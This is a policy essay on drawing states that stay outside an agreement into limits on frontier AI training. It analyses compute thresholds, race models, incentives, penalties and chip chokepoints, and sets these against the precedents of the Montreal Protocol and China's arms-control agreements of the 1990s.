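# Bringing states outside an agreement into limits on frontier AI training

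## Training limits, states outside them, and what makes joining worthwhile

A training limit is an agreed cap on the computation that anyone may use to train one AI model, or on how fast that cap rises. During training, developers feed a model huge amounts of data and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Some researchers, and by 2026 some heads of AI companies, want governments to cap or slow frontier training runs, those at or near the largest scale of their time, because they fear systems that nobody can control. A cap that only some states accept would not bind other states that can train such models themselves. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on how to deal with those states comes from theory, from older treaties on other dangers,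 and from the dispute over chips between the United States and China.

### Counting computation

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to its notes, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen H100s (a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia) perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take those sixteen chips nearly two years, or 1,600 chips about a week, ignoring the losses from wiring more chips together.

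*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a treaty can also set its threshold as processing speed, in FLOP per second. Inspectors can check speed by counting chips, because it is a property of the hardware, whereas to enforce a limit on total compute they have to know what the chips ran and for how long.

The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before someone trains it. The amount of computation can be known in advance, though it is an imperfect proxy for capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that AI would keep improving even under a ceiling below the usual training scale at the time, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Finke also expects signatories to raise the ceiling in steps as conditions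 allow. A training limit on its own is therefore closer to pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) than to a halt.

### How one outsider undoes a limit

In this section, the coalition is the group of states that have accepted the limit, and an outsider is a state that has not. An outsider with few chips is a minor problem, but one large enough to train frontier models can make the limit pointless, most directly by overtaking the coalition.

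Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long that takes in a model with two countries. The follower's capability $F_B$ grows from two sources, its own research and whatever leaks across from the leader, whose capability is $F$:

$$\dot F_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that leaks across each month, about 0.11 in Gan's calibration. The follower starts six months behind and at first draws 81 percent of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader then stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, rather than six, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute (chips and the computing work they can do) as the leader, the time drops to 4.4 months. These figures come from a scenario's assumptions, not measurements, but the difference between 12 and 4.4 months is a first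 hint of why chips matter so much.

Finke uses an estimate that American models lead Chinese ones by around seven months. President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On either figure, a leader that stopped alone would not stay ahead for long.

An outside state can also weaken the limits more slowly, and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence and drafted the treaty above, lists several ways this could happen. Few people can advance the frontier, so even a handful of researchers moving to the outsider would shift the balance. Firms there have no compliance costs and can undercut firms inside the coalition, which then have strong reason to lobby their own governments against joining. Members can secretly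 carry out forbidden research on the outsider's territory. If the outsider keeps improving algorithms and chip designs, dangerous training runs will also require less hardware, which weakens the limit for everyone.

The limit can also collapse before an outside state has overtaken anyone. Finke imagines a state that was well behind acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreed ceiling and starting to build the data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. This is prudent for each member, but it means that a single data centre under construction in an outside state can be enough to make members withdraw.

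### Why a large state stays out

As of December 2026 neither the United States nor China accepts a training limit, so either could be the state outside an agreement. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In September, China's foreign ministry had responded to American calls for a slowdown by warning against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

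The most obvious reason for a state to stay outside an agreement is the hope of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, and how bad its government thinks a loss of control would be. The problem of outside states appears most clearly in the case called "subversion", where the front-runner is worried enough to pause and the laggard races because it sees a small window to overtake. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, described China similarly, as behind but close enough to believe it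 can catch up. The paper's four cases do not include the reverse, in which the front-runner races while the laggard pauses, although American policy in 2026 makes that a real possibility.

A modest payment will not persuade a government to join if it expects to win the most valuable technology in history. Either its chance of winning or the value of the prize has to fall. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing rational at a lower level of fear, which suggests that a believable promise to share the benefits of AI could partly substitute for pressure.

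A government may also want the limit but stay out because it expects the others to cheat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this problem as close to inescapable. It models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, $U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$, so any state that pauses alone loses. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumption. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that the race is so dangerous for everyone that a state would break an agreement only if it believed another was breaking it, and that verification could therefore be far from perfect. This seems right for two states that both fear the technology, but not for the laggard in the subversion case, which races even though it knows the leader has stopped.

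Where distrust is the obstacle, the remedy is inspection and visible restraint. Distrust also becomes harder to remedy over time. In Gan's model, installed compute keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that secretly restarts training needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later.

Some governments may not believe that frontier AI is dangerous, and to them a training limit has only drawbacks. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings of AI company heads "a hoax". Beijing's position is harder to read. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao describes official Chinese guidance that names self-improving models and models that deceive their evaluators, but gives no outside evaluator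 an enforceable right to follow training. The way to persuade a sceptical government is with evidence from joint tests, shared incident reports and scientists it already trusts. Payments and sanctions can get a sceptic to sign anyway, but a state that signed to get chips has little reason to stay once it can make its own.

Commercial gain is easier to bargain over because it has a price. The Chinese government presents AI as a source of growth and national power, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, and American firms have revenue at stake on a similar scale. A coalition can offer compute, money or market access in return. It can also take the gain away. For example, MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from states that stay outside.

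States may also object to living under rules that foreigners wrote. Mint reported that the state-backed Global Times read the slowdown proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a scheme to hold China back and shut it out of AI governance. Trump's use of the word "globalist" expresses much the same resentment in the United States. Pressure may well make that resentment worse, since a sanction looks like one more foreign rule. Offering states a share in the drafting, equal duties and a clean right to leave is more promising.

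### The joining condition

International law has no court or police force that can compel a state to sign a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, draws the consequence: an agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state finds it worthwhile to join and to stay given what the others will do. For an outsider facing a training limit, that comes down to one comparison. The state joins when the value of being inside, plus the incentives, is at least the value of staying out, minus the expected penalty:

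$$V_{in} + B \;\geq\; V_{out} - qP$$

$V_{in}$ is the value of membership by itself, mainly the safety that comes from everyone's restraint. $B$ is the incentive the outsider gains by joining. $V_{out}$ is the value the outsider expects from carrying on alone, including its chance of winning. $P$ is the penalty the coalition threatens to impose, and $q$ is the outsider's estimate of the probability that the coalition will impose it.

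An incentive and a threatened penalty can together persuade a state to join when neither would be enough alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership alone is worth 40 to the state and staying out is worth 100. If the coalition offers an incentive of 35, joining is worth 75, so the state stays out. If the coalition instead threatens a penalty of 50, which the state thinks it will carry out with probability 0.8, the expected penalty is 40. Staying out is then worth 60 and joining 40, so the state still stays out. With both the incentive and the threat, joining is worth 75 and staying out 60, so the state joins.

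The result is sensitive to $q$. If the outsider thinks the threat has only a 0.4 chance of being real, the expected penalty halves to 20, staying out is worth 80, and the same package fails. Barrett's account gives good reason to expect such doubt, because a sanction usually also hurts the states that impose it. The more a state stands to gain by staying out, the larger the penalty has to be, and larger penalties are less credible. An outsider with counter-leverage (the means to hurt coalition members in return) can lower $q$ further.

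Economists have studied the same inequality mostly for climate treaties. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that without penalties on non-members, only very small or ineffective coalitions hold together. For example, ten identical countries would settle into five pairs. With a small uniform tariff on imports from outsiders, a large coalition with deep emission cuts becomes stable. Later work qualifies this optimistic result. Hagen and Schneider (2021) found that when outsiders retaliate, trade sanctions make membership less attractive while the coalition is small and more attractive only once it is large. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found cases in which an embargo on free riders was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

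A training limit differs from these climate models in two ways, one that makes cooperation harder and one that makes it easier. A country that keeps burning coal benefits from everyone else's restraint but doesn't gain command over them, whereas a country that keeps training frontier models might, so $V_{out}$ is larger and harder to offset. But very few states can train at the frontier. Barrett notes that two players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by reciprocity even if they are free to renegotiate, and that this is no longer guaranteed with three or more. If the United States and China are the only two whose training runs really matter, limiting training is a more tractable problem than limiting emissions.

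Barrett also gives a fairness reason for pairing penalties with payments. Some states do not care about the harm that a treaty addresses, and punishing them for staying out looks unfair unless someone compensates them for the cost of joining. A government that thinks AI risk is a hoax is in roughly that position.

### Where leadership enters

Leadership means that coalition members accept limits first, or accept stricter ones, so that others have reason to follow. It affects the joining condition through $V_{in}$. Suppose membership is worth 60 to the outsider if the others keep to the limit and 10 if they cheat. If the outsider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they will keep to it, membership is worth 40, as above. If members have already stopped their largest runs and let inspectors look, the outsider's estimate might rise to 80 percent, which would make membership worth 50. With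 the incentive of 35, being inside would then be worth 85, more than the 80 from staying outside that kept the outsider from joining when the coalition's threat was weak.

But restraint by the leaders also makes the race easier to win for any state still racing, which raises $V_{out}$. If the leaders' pause raises the value of staying out from 100 to 110, the outsider compares 85 inside with 90 outside and keeps going. Whether the outsider joins or keeps racing after the leaders go first depends on which of these two effects is larger. The coalition can influence that only if it has some control over what the outsider is able to do in the meantime.

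### Where chips enter

Most proposals rely on the supply of advanced chips for leverage over states outside the agreement. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the great majority of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins each one to its memory. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms can perform it that their governments can cut other countries off. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad.

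Denying chips to the outsider lowers $V_{out}$ directly, because a state short of compute has a worse chance of winning and takes longer to catch up. Suppose denial lowers the value of staying out from 100 to 70. The incentive of 35, which brings the value of joining to 75, is then enough without any further penalty. Access to the same chips can also be the incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that states would take part in a control regime to keep their supply, whether or not they agreed with it at the start. Control over chips can therefore both lower $V_{out}$ and raise the value of joining, provided the outsider believes that joining will restore its supply. If it believes the controls are really meant to keep it behind and will stay whatever it does, denial still lowers $V_{out}$, but the offer of chips gives it no incentive to join.

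Tracking chips helps with distrust between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers can spread a covert training run over many small sites. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends an agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8. Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. At least hundreds of thousands have no known owner.

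Denying chips to outside states is never fully effective, and it becomes less effective over time. An outsider can smuggle chips, rent them remotely in another country's data centre, look for methods that need less compute, or build its own supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that controls give states a reason to do most of this. The 70 in the example would gradually rise again over the years, so a coalition that relies on denial has to use it to get outsiders to join before it loses its effect.

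A coalition's control over AI hardware also depends heavily on which state is outside. MIRI judges that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That is plausible, but it assumes that the two states most likely to refuse have already joined. A coalition without China could hold every chokepoint in the hardware supply chain. If the United States stayed out, the coalition could still hold ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers, but it would lack Nvidia's designs and Micron's memory. Its members would also be cutting off the country that several of them depend on for their defence.

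## The ozone treaty: a trade ban on non-members and a fund for joining

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists warned that it could be destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had combined a trade ban on non-members with a fund for countries that joined.

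### The leaders' early restraint

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, almost a decade before the treaty. Ten years later, on 15 March 1988, a scientific assessment concluded that the Antarctic ozone hole would remain forever unless CFC emissions fell by more than 85 percent. Nine days after that, the American chemical company Du Pont announced that it would leave the CFC business and called for new worldwide controls, according to Rajan's *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (1994). In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end its use of CFCs by 2000, and the United States followed.

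This restraint cost less than it appeared to. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the companies making CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Rajan found that Indian officials saw the treaty as rules that protected the polluters' profits and made poor countries more dependent on Western firms. Leadership helped to build a large membership, but it did not persuade India.

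### The trade ban and the grace period

Article 4 of the treaty governs trade with non-members. The original text, in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Control of trade with non-Parties*, gave members one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of CFCs and halons (related gases for fighting fires) from non-members. The amended text sets the date for this ban as 1 January 1990. Members also had three years to list products that contain these chemicals, and had to ban imports of those products from non-members within a year of the list taking effect. They had five years to decide whether they could extend the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged this extension impracticable, and members never adopted it.

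Members also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and not offer new subsidies or credit for them. But they could exempt a non-member that was complying in full and had reported its data, so states were penalized more for their conduct than for failing to sign.

The original treaty would have banned developing-country members, but not industrial ones, from exporting the chemicals to non-members starting in 1993. India, which had not joined, objected that this was unfair and asked the members either to drop the ban or to apply it to everyone. In 1990 they applied it to everyone, which made staying outside the treaty less attractive.

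Developing countries that joined the treaty could delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. India made about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, less than 10 grams per person, so joining would have required almost nothing of it for a decade. The U.S. Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1988), a cable to the embassies in Beijing and New Delhi, listed this grace period and the import ban among the points to raise. It added that neither China nor India should want to look like a "pollution haven".

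These arguments did not work well. By mid-1990 only 26 of the 130 countries eligible for the grace period had joined, by Rajan's count.

### What China and India asked for

India had sent only an observer to Montreal, and the trade ban surprised its government. At a conference in London in March 1989, its environment minister, Z. A. Ansari, rejected the treaty as it stood. He argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy through a global fund. China argued similarly and wanted the technology for substitutes free of charge.

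The two governments then put figures on their demands. In June 1989 Indian officials and CFC companies estimated that India would need $2 billion, with $1.2 billion for converting plants and producing substitutes and $800 million for ten years of running costs. A year later, China estimated that it would need about $40 million for the first three years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

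Both countries could also do harm by staying out. In early 1990 the press reported that an Indian firm had won a contract to build a CFC plant in Iraq. European negotiators took this as a show of strength, although Rajan reports that the Indian delegates had not known about the deal. India and China also kept in close touch in the final months of bargaining, which made it harder to win over one without the other.

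The United States nearly blocked the fund in May 1990, when the White House, worried about setting a precedent for global warming, insisted that the World Bank pay out of existing resources. The other industrial countries objected, and so did American politicians of both parties and the CFC producers, who thought the fund was a small price for the developing countries' cooperation. The White House gave in shortly before the members met in London in June. At that meeting, the members agreed to end CFC use entirely by 2000, with the ten-year delay for developing countries, and settled most of the outsiders' demands.

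| Demand | Outcome in London, June 1990 |
|---|---|
| A fund for all the extra costs of switching | A Multilateral Fund for "agreed incremental costs", which industrial countries pay for |
| Money on top of existing aid | Accepted |
| An equal say in running the fund | Seven seats for each side; decisions need a majority of both |
| Technology on non-commercial terms | A promise to take "every practicable step" towards transfer on fair terms, with no guarantee |
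| Duties that depend on receiving help | Text linking poor countries' capacity to comply to money and technology, with a review by 1995 |
| No limits at all on developing countries (India only) | Rejected |

The members reserved part of the money for newcomers. UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set the budget for the first three years at $160 million, with up to $80 million more as further countries joined. The terms name no country, but Rajan explains that the reserve was meant particularly for India and China. Britain put the same condition on its own pledge, offering at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). The members evidently added the reserve, because in December 1992, when both India and China had joined, a British minister told parliament about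 Britain's share of a "US$240 million fund" (Hansard, 1992). However, the Multilateral Fund's own table of budgets still gives $160 million for 1991 to 1993.

The bargain's weak part was technology transfer. The Indian magazine Down To Earth later complained in *Smelly bargain* that industrial countries preferred to sell finished substitutes and were extremely reluctant to share the know-how for making them.

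### Whether the ban or the money moved them

The order of events suggests that the fund did more than the trade ban to persuade both governments to join. They had known about the trade ban since 1987, and the ban on imports of the chemicals had applied to them since January 1990, yet they stayed out. On the last day of the London meeting, after the fund had been agreed, both delegations said they would recommend joining. Maneka Gandhi, by then India's environment minister, told a newspaper that India had agreed "because the developed countries agreed to all our conditions". In August, she told the upper house of India's parliament that joining would cost the government nothing, because the fund would cover the extra cost of new technology (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1990).

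But Gandhi also said that India could not have held out for long, and that "some years later we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions". A minister defending a deal at home has reason to make the alternative sound bad, but Rajan found the same expectation among Indian policymakers before the deal, along with concern for India's reputation and a growing belief that ozone loss threatened everyone. India had a small surplus of CFCs to export and had begun selling refrigerators to the Soviet Union, a member, and to the Middle East. The ban on products such as refrigerators had not yet begun, because the list of banned products was not due until 1992.

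Most plausibly, the ban made India expect to join sooner or later, while the fund determined when it joined and on what terms. There is less evidence on China. Its modest request and quick entry suggest that it found the offer good enough, but they don't show how much it feared the ban.

### Why the ban could hold the treaty together

The trade ban also changed how each country's decision to join depended on what others did. Without a ban, a country can stay out and still benefit from the ozone layer that others pay to repair, however many of them join. Barrett argues that trade sanctions turn joining into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing.

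An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a country trades the banned goods with 100 others, its trade with each is worth 1, and complying with the treaty would cost it 40. It loses its trade with non-members if it joins, and with members if it stays out. If 60 of the others have joined, staying out costs it 60, while joining costs 40 in lost trade plus 40 in compliance, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, staying out costs 80 and joining costs 60, so it joins. The tipping point is 70 members. Beyond that, the treaty is self-enforcing, since any member that left would be worse off. If a fund pays 30 of the compliance cost, the tipping point falls to 55.

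By June 1990 the treaty had 60 members, which accounted for over 90 percent of the world's production and consumption of the chemicals. The treaty was probably well past its tipping point, measured by trade.

All this depends on countries believing that members will cut off trade. Barrett argues that they believed it because of leakage, the movement of factories and sales abroad when members cut production and outsiders do not. Banning imports from outsiders therefore protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer, which gave members a selfish reason to carry out the threat. It also helped that the treaty limits both each member's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not close its factories and import the same gases instead.

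Barrett slightly overstates the case in writing that the members never had to impose the restrictions. The import ban was legally in force against China and India for a year or more before they joined, although neither country seems to have lost much trade. The threat also worked on a member, Russia, which warned that it would miss its targets but backed down when the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade.

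The fund supplied the compensation that Barrett thinks a fair penalty needs. According to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the fund ensured that joining left a poor country no worse off, while the ban penalised it for staying out. Because the fund covered the cost of membership, even a modest penalty could satisfy the joining condition. But someone had to make the rich countries pay, and the American reversal in 1990 showed how easily that could fail.

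### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus took the idea of a trade penalty much further in his 2015 "climate club" model, in which members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff is uniform, members don't have to work out how much carbon went into each product, which would be close to impossible. A country joins if the tariff on its exports would cost it more than the carbon price.

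Nordhaus found that a low tariff is enough to hold a large club together. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a tariff of 3 percent gives countries a strong incentive to join a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal that draws on the same model, reports high participation at prices of up to $50 with a tariff of 4 percent. Deeper cuts would need cheaper technology. So a small tariff can support moderate cuts, but it becomes less able to hold members as the club requires more of them.

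Raising the tariff would make the threat less credible. Barrett also warned in 2008 that countries may answer a blunt penalty with a trade war, especially if they had no part in writing the rules. Hagen and Schneider's work on retaliation suggests that this danger is greatest while the club is small. The Niskanen Center adds that members would struggle to agree on one carbon price, and that tariffs raise prices and make economies less efficient. Barrett thought that even the ozone ban probably broke the world trade rule against discrimination, although nobody had complained. A tariff on everything a country sells would be much more likely to draw a complaint.

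Money might help here as well. In some of the cases that Eichner and Pethig modelled, an embargo could have held a global agreement together, but the threat of one was credible only with payments between members.

### What made ozone easy

The conditions for the ozone treaty were unusually good. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and the benefit of preventing it far exceeded the cost of replacing the chemicals. A few industrial countries produced most of the chemicals, and most of those countries were members from the start. Substitutes already existed for some uses, and the firms developing substitutes for the other uses stood to profit from them.

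China and India mattered mainly for what they might produce later. India made less than half a percent of the world's CFCs when the negotiations began, so it had little to give up. Bringing in developing countries also cost little. According to Barrett, contributions to the Multilateral Fund for all of them had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, not much more than India had first asked for on its own.

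## China and the arms-control agreements of the 1990s

China gave up little by joining the ozone treaty. Over the next five years, it also accepted limits on activities it valued more: selling missiles, selling nuclear technology and testing nuclear weapons. It had denounced some of these agreements for years before signing them, as Gill and Medeiros recall in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. The United States used sanctions and rewards to curb the missile sales. Hardly anyone paid or threatened China to stop nuclear tests, yet stopping them was probably the largest sacrifice it made.

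### Missile exports

In 1987 seven industrial countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Under its guidelines, members restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram warhead at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and know-how to build them. The regime is not a treaty and nobody monitors it, so in 1990 the American Congress passed a law penalizing foreign exporters. According to the Congressional Research Service's September 1996 report *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, China complained that the founders had never invited it.

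The dispute was mainly over the M-11, a mobile missile that China was selling to Pakistan. Press reports put its range at about 290 kilometres, just under the 300-kilometre limit, but American officials judged that it could carry 500 kilograms the full 300. The United States held back exports three times between 1991 and 2000, and each time released them in return for a promise from China.

| Years | What the United States held back | What China promised | What China got back | What reports alleged afterwards |
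|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | High-speed computers, satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, missile technology | To follow the regime's original guidelines | All of these, in March 1992 | About two dozen M-11s in Pakistan by December 1992 |
| 1993–94 | Missile-related goods, including components of some satellites; US government contracts | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | All of these, in November 1994 | Missile parts for Pakistan in 1995, and help with a missile factory there |
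| 2000 | Reviews of licences for satellite launches | Not to help any country build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish a list of controlled exports | Licence reviews, and a waiver of penalties for past help to Pakistan and Iran | Twelve shipments of missile parts to Pakistan in early 2001 |

Satellites had a role similar to that of AI chips in the export controls of the 2020s, because China wanted them and American firms were eager to sell them. China also earned money and prestige by launching other countries' satellites. A 1989 agreement let it launch nine American-built satellites up to 1994, at $40–50 million each, for a total of perhaps $400 million. By comparison, Pakistan's reported payments for the M-11 missile, including a sum agreed in 1994, came to about $98 million.

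Financially, China would have done better to stop selling missiles, but the sales also gave it influence in South Asia. The money from missiles and satellite launches also went to different people, since one state company sold the M-11 missile and another launched satellites. The Congressional Research Service noted that many of the arms merchants were related to top leaders. A penalty on the country as a whole therefore did not necessarily hurt the people who could stop the sales.

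China also worded its promises loosely. In November 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, announced the first promise in Beijing with no Chinese official beside him. China's foreign ministry then said only that it "may consider observing" the guidelines. The foreign minister followed with a letter in February 1992, but neither government published it. The 1994 promise was public, and both sides signed it. It covered any missile "inherently capable" of the forbidden range and payload, so China could no longer point to the M-11's advertised range. But it did not cover missile parts and technology, whose export the sanctions had punished.

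China's November 2000 pledge on missile exports closed that gap on paper. It was plainly a swap, since the State Department announced the sanctions waiver and resumed licensing less than an hour after China announced the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

China had good reason to doubt that the penalties would last. A week after the sanctions of August 1993, an American official said the United States was ready "at any time" to discuss lifting them. The satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied for an exemption. That November the White House offered a waiver in return for a firmer promise, and China held out for almost another year.

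The law itself may have made enforcement harder by giving the American government a reason not to find a breach. By the mid-1990s most American intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 complete M-11 missiles were stored in crates at a Pakistani air base. An official finding to that effect would have triggered much harsher sanctions, including the loss of all licences for arms and other controlled goods for at least two years. The Clinton administration took eight years to make the finding and then waived the penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015).

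On 1 September 2001 the Bush administration sanctioned a Chinese company for helping Pakistan's missile programme and stopped satellite exports again. Talks in October made no progress, and the State Department said it was "disappointed", as the Arms Control Association (2001) reported. This time the United States did not quickly waive the sanctions. In August 2002 China finally published its export regulations, with a control list modelled on the regime's own. The sanctions may have prompted this, but Chinese officials were also preparing for a summit with President Bush that October.

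In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Admission required consensus, which the 34 members did not reach at their meeting in Seoul that October. An American official explained that the Chinese were "not there yet" on export controls and behaviour, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). A year later the members avoided the question, SpaceNews reported. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page that NTI stopped updating in April 2026, still lists the application as under review.

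The missile regime's members had reasons to refuse China admission. American law largely exempts countries in the regime from missile sanctions, so admission would have shielded Chinese firms that were still accused of illicit sales. But the refusal also took away membership, the main incentive the regime could offer China. The ozone treaty's members had set money aside for China before it joined, whereas the missile regime's members could not promise admission because any one of them could block it.

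The sanctions and promises had some effect. Medeiros (2002), in the doctoral thesis *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, found that by the early 2000s Chinese missile sales had shrunk to dual-use help (goods with both civilian and military uses) for a few countries. That help still substantially aided the programmes of Pakistan and Iran.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

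The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. China had long rejected the treaty as discriminatory against developing countries. In August 1991 its premier, Li Peng, announced that China had agreed in principle to join, and it joined on 9 March 1992.

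France, like China, had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades. It announced in June 1991 that it would join, and did so in August 1992. If China had still refused, it would have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

The Congressional Research Service listed four other pressures on China at the time. Western governments had shunned it since June 1989, when its army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programmes and turned attention to countries that sold such technology. Chinese leaders feared losing most-favoured-nation status, which kept American tariffs on Chinese exports at normal rates. The missile sanctions of June 1991 were still in force.

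The sanctions cannot explain how the shift began. According to Medeiros's *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001), China had decided by early 1990 to attend a conference of the treaty's members for the first time. Medeiros gives more weight to two changes abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to wind down their arms race, which China had always said should come before limits on anyone else. This especially helped to win over the Chinese military. Developing countries were also dropping their objections to the treaty, so China could no longer claim to stand with them by staying out. Medeiros judges these two changes necessary, and possibly sufficient, for China to join.

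China also gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It kept its arsenal, could go on modernising it, and could still sell reactors as long as international inspectors had access to what it sold. On 31 December 1991, ten weeks before joining, it signed a $500 million contract to build a reactor in Pakistan, which Germany and France had declined to supply. Because so many pressures acted at once and joining required so little of China, its accession is weak evidence about which pressure mattered most.

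China's interest in buying civil nuclear technology gave the United States leverage only later. The two countries had signed an agreement on nuclear trade in 1985, but Congress made exports depend on presidential assurances about China's conduct, and no president had given them by 1996. Early that year the press reported that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for machines that enrich uranium. The deal was worth only about $70,000, but the United States suspended export financing for business in China for a month. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that full sanctions would hurt them. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, and the next day China promised to supply nuclear goods only to facilities under international inspection.

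In October 1997 China went further and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, President Clinton promised to put the 1985 agreement into effect, which would allow American firms to sell reactors to China. China also issued export rules that matched international standards, and in 2004 the main group of nuclear exporters admitted it. American officials reported some worrying Chinese contacts with Iran in later years, and China went on building reactors in Pakistan. Even so, this bargain worked better than the missile deals. China got continuing trade that it wanted for its own sake, and it later joined the nuclear exporters' group, while the missile exporters' group refused to admit it.

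### The nuclear test ban

Limits on nuclear testing are the closest precedent for limits on AI training, because a test explosion is a step in developing a new weapon, much as a training run is a step in developing a new AI model. A state that stops testing keeps its existing warheads but finds it much harder to be sure that a new design works.

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France paused testing in 1992, resumed in 1995 and finished in January 1996. China kept testing while it negotiated a complete ban with the others at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where talks had begun in 1994.

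China had two main objections to the draft. It wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for large construction works, but no other nuclear power backed this, and China dropped the demand on 6 June 1996. It also resisted inspections on its soil. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the treaty's governing council voted to stop it, while China wanted the council to vote to approve each one. China won that point, then asked that approval require the votes of 34 of the council's 51 members, while others preferred a simple majority of 26. The two governments settled on 30.

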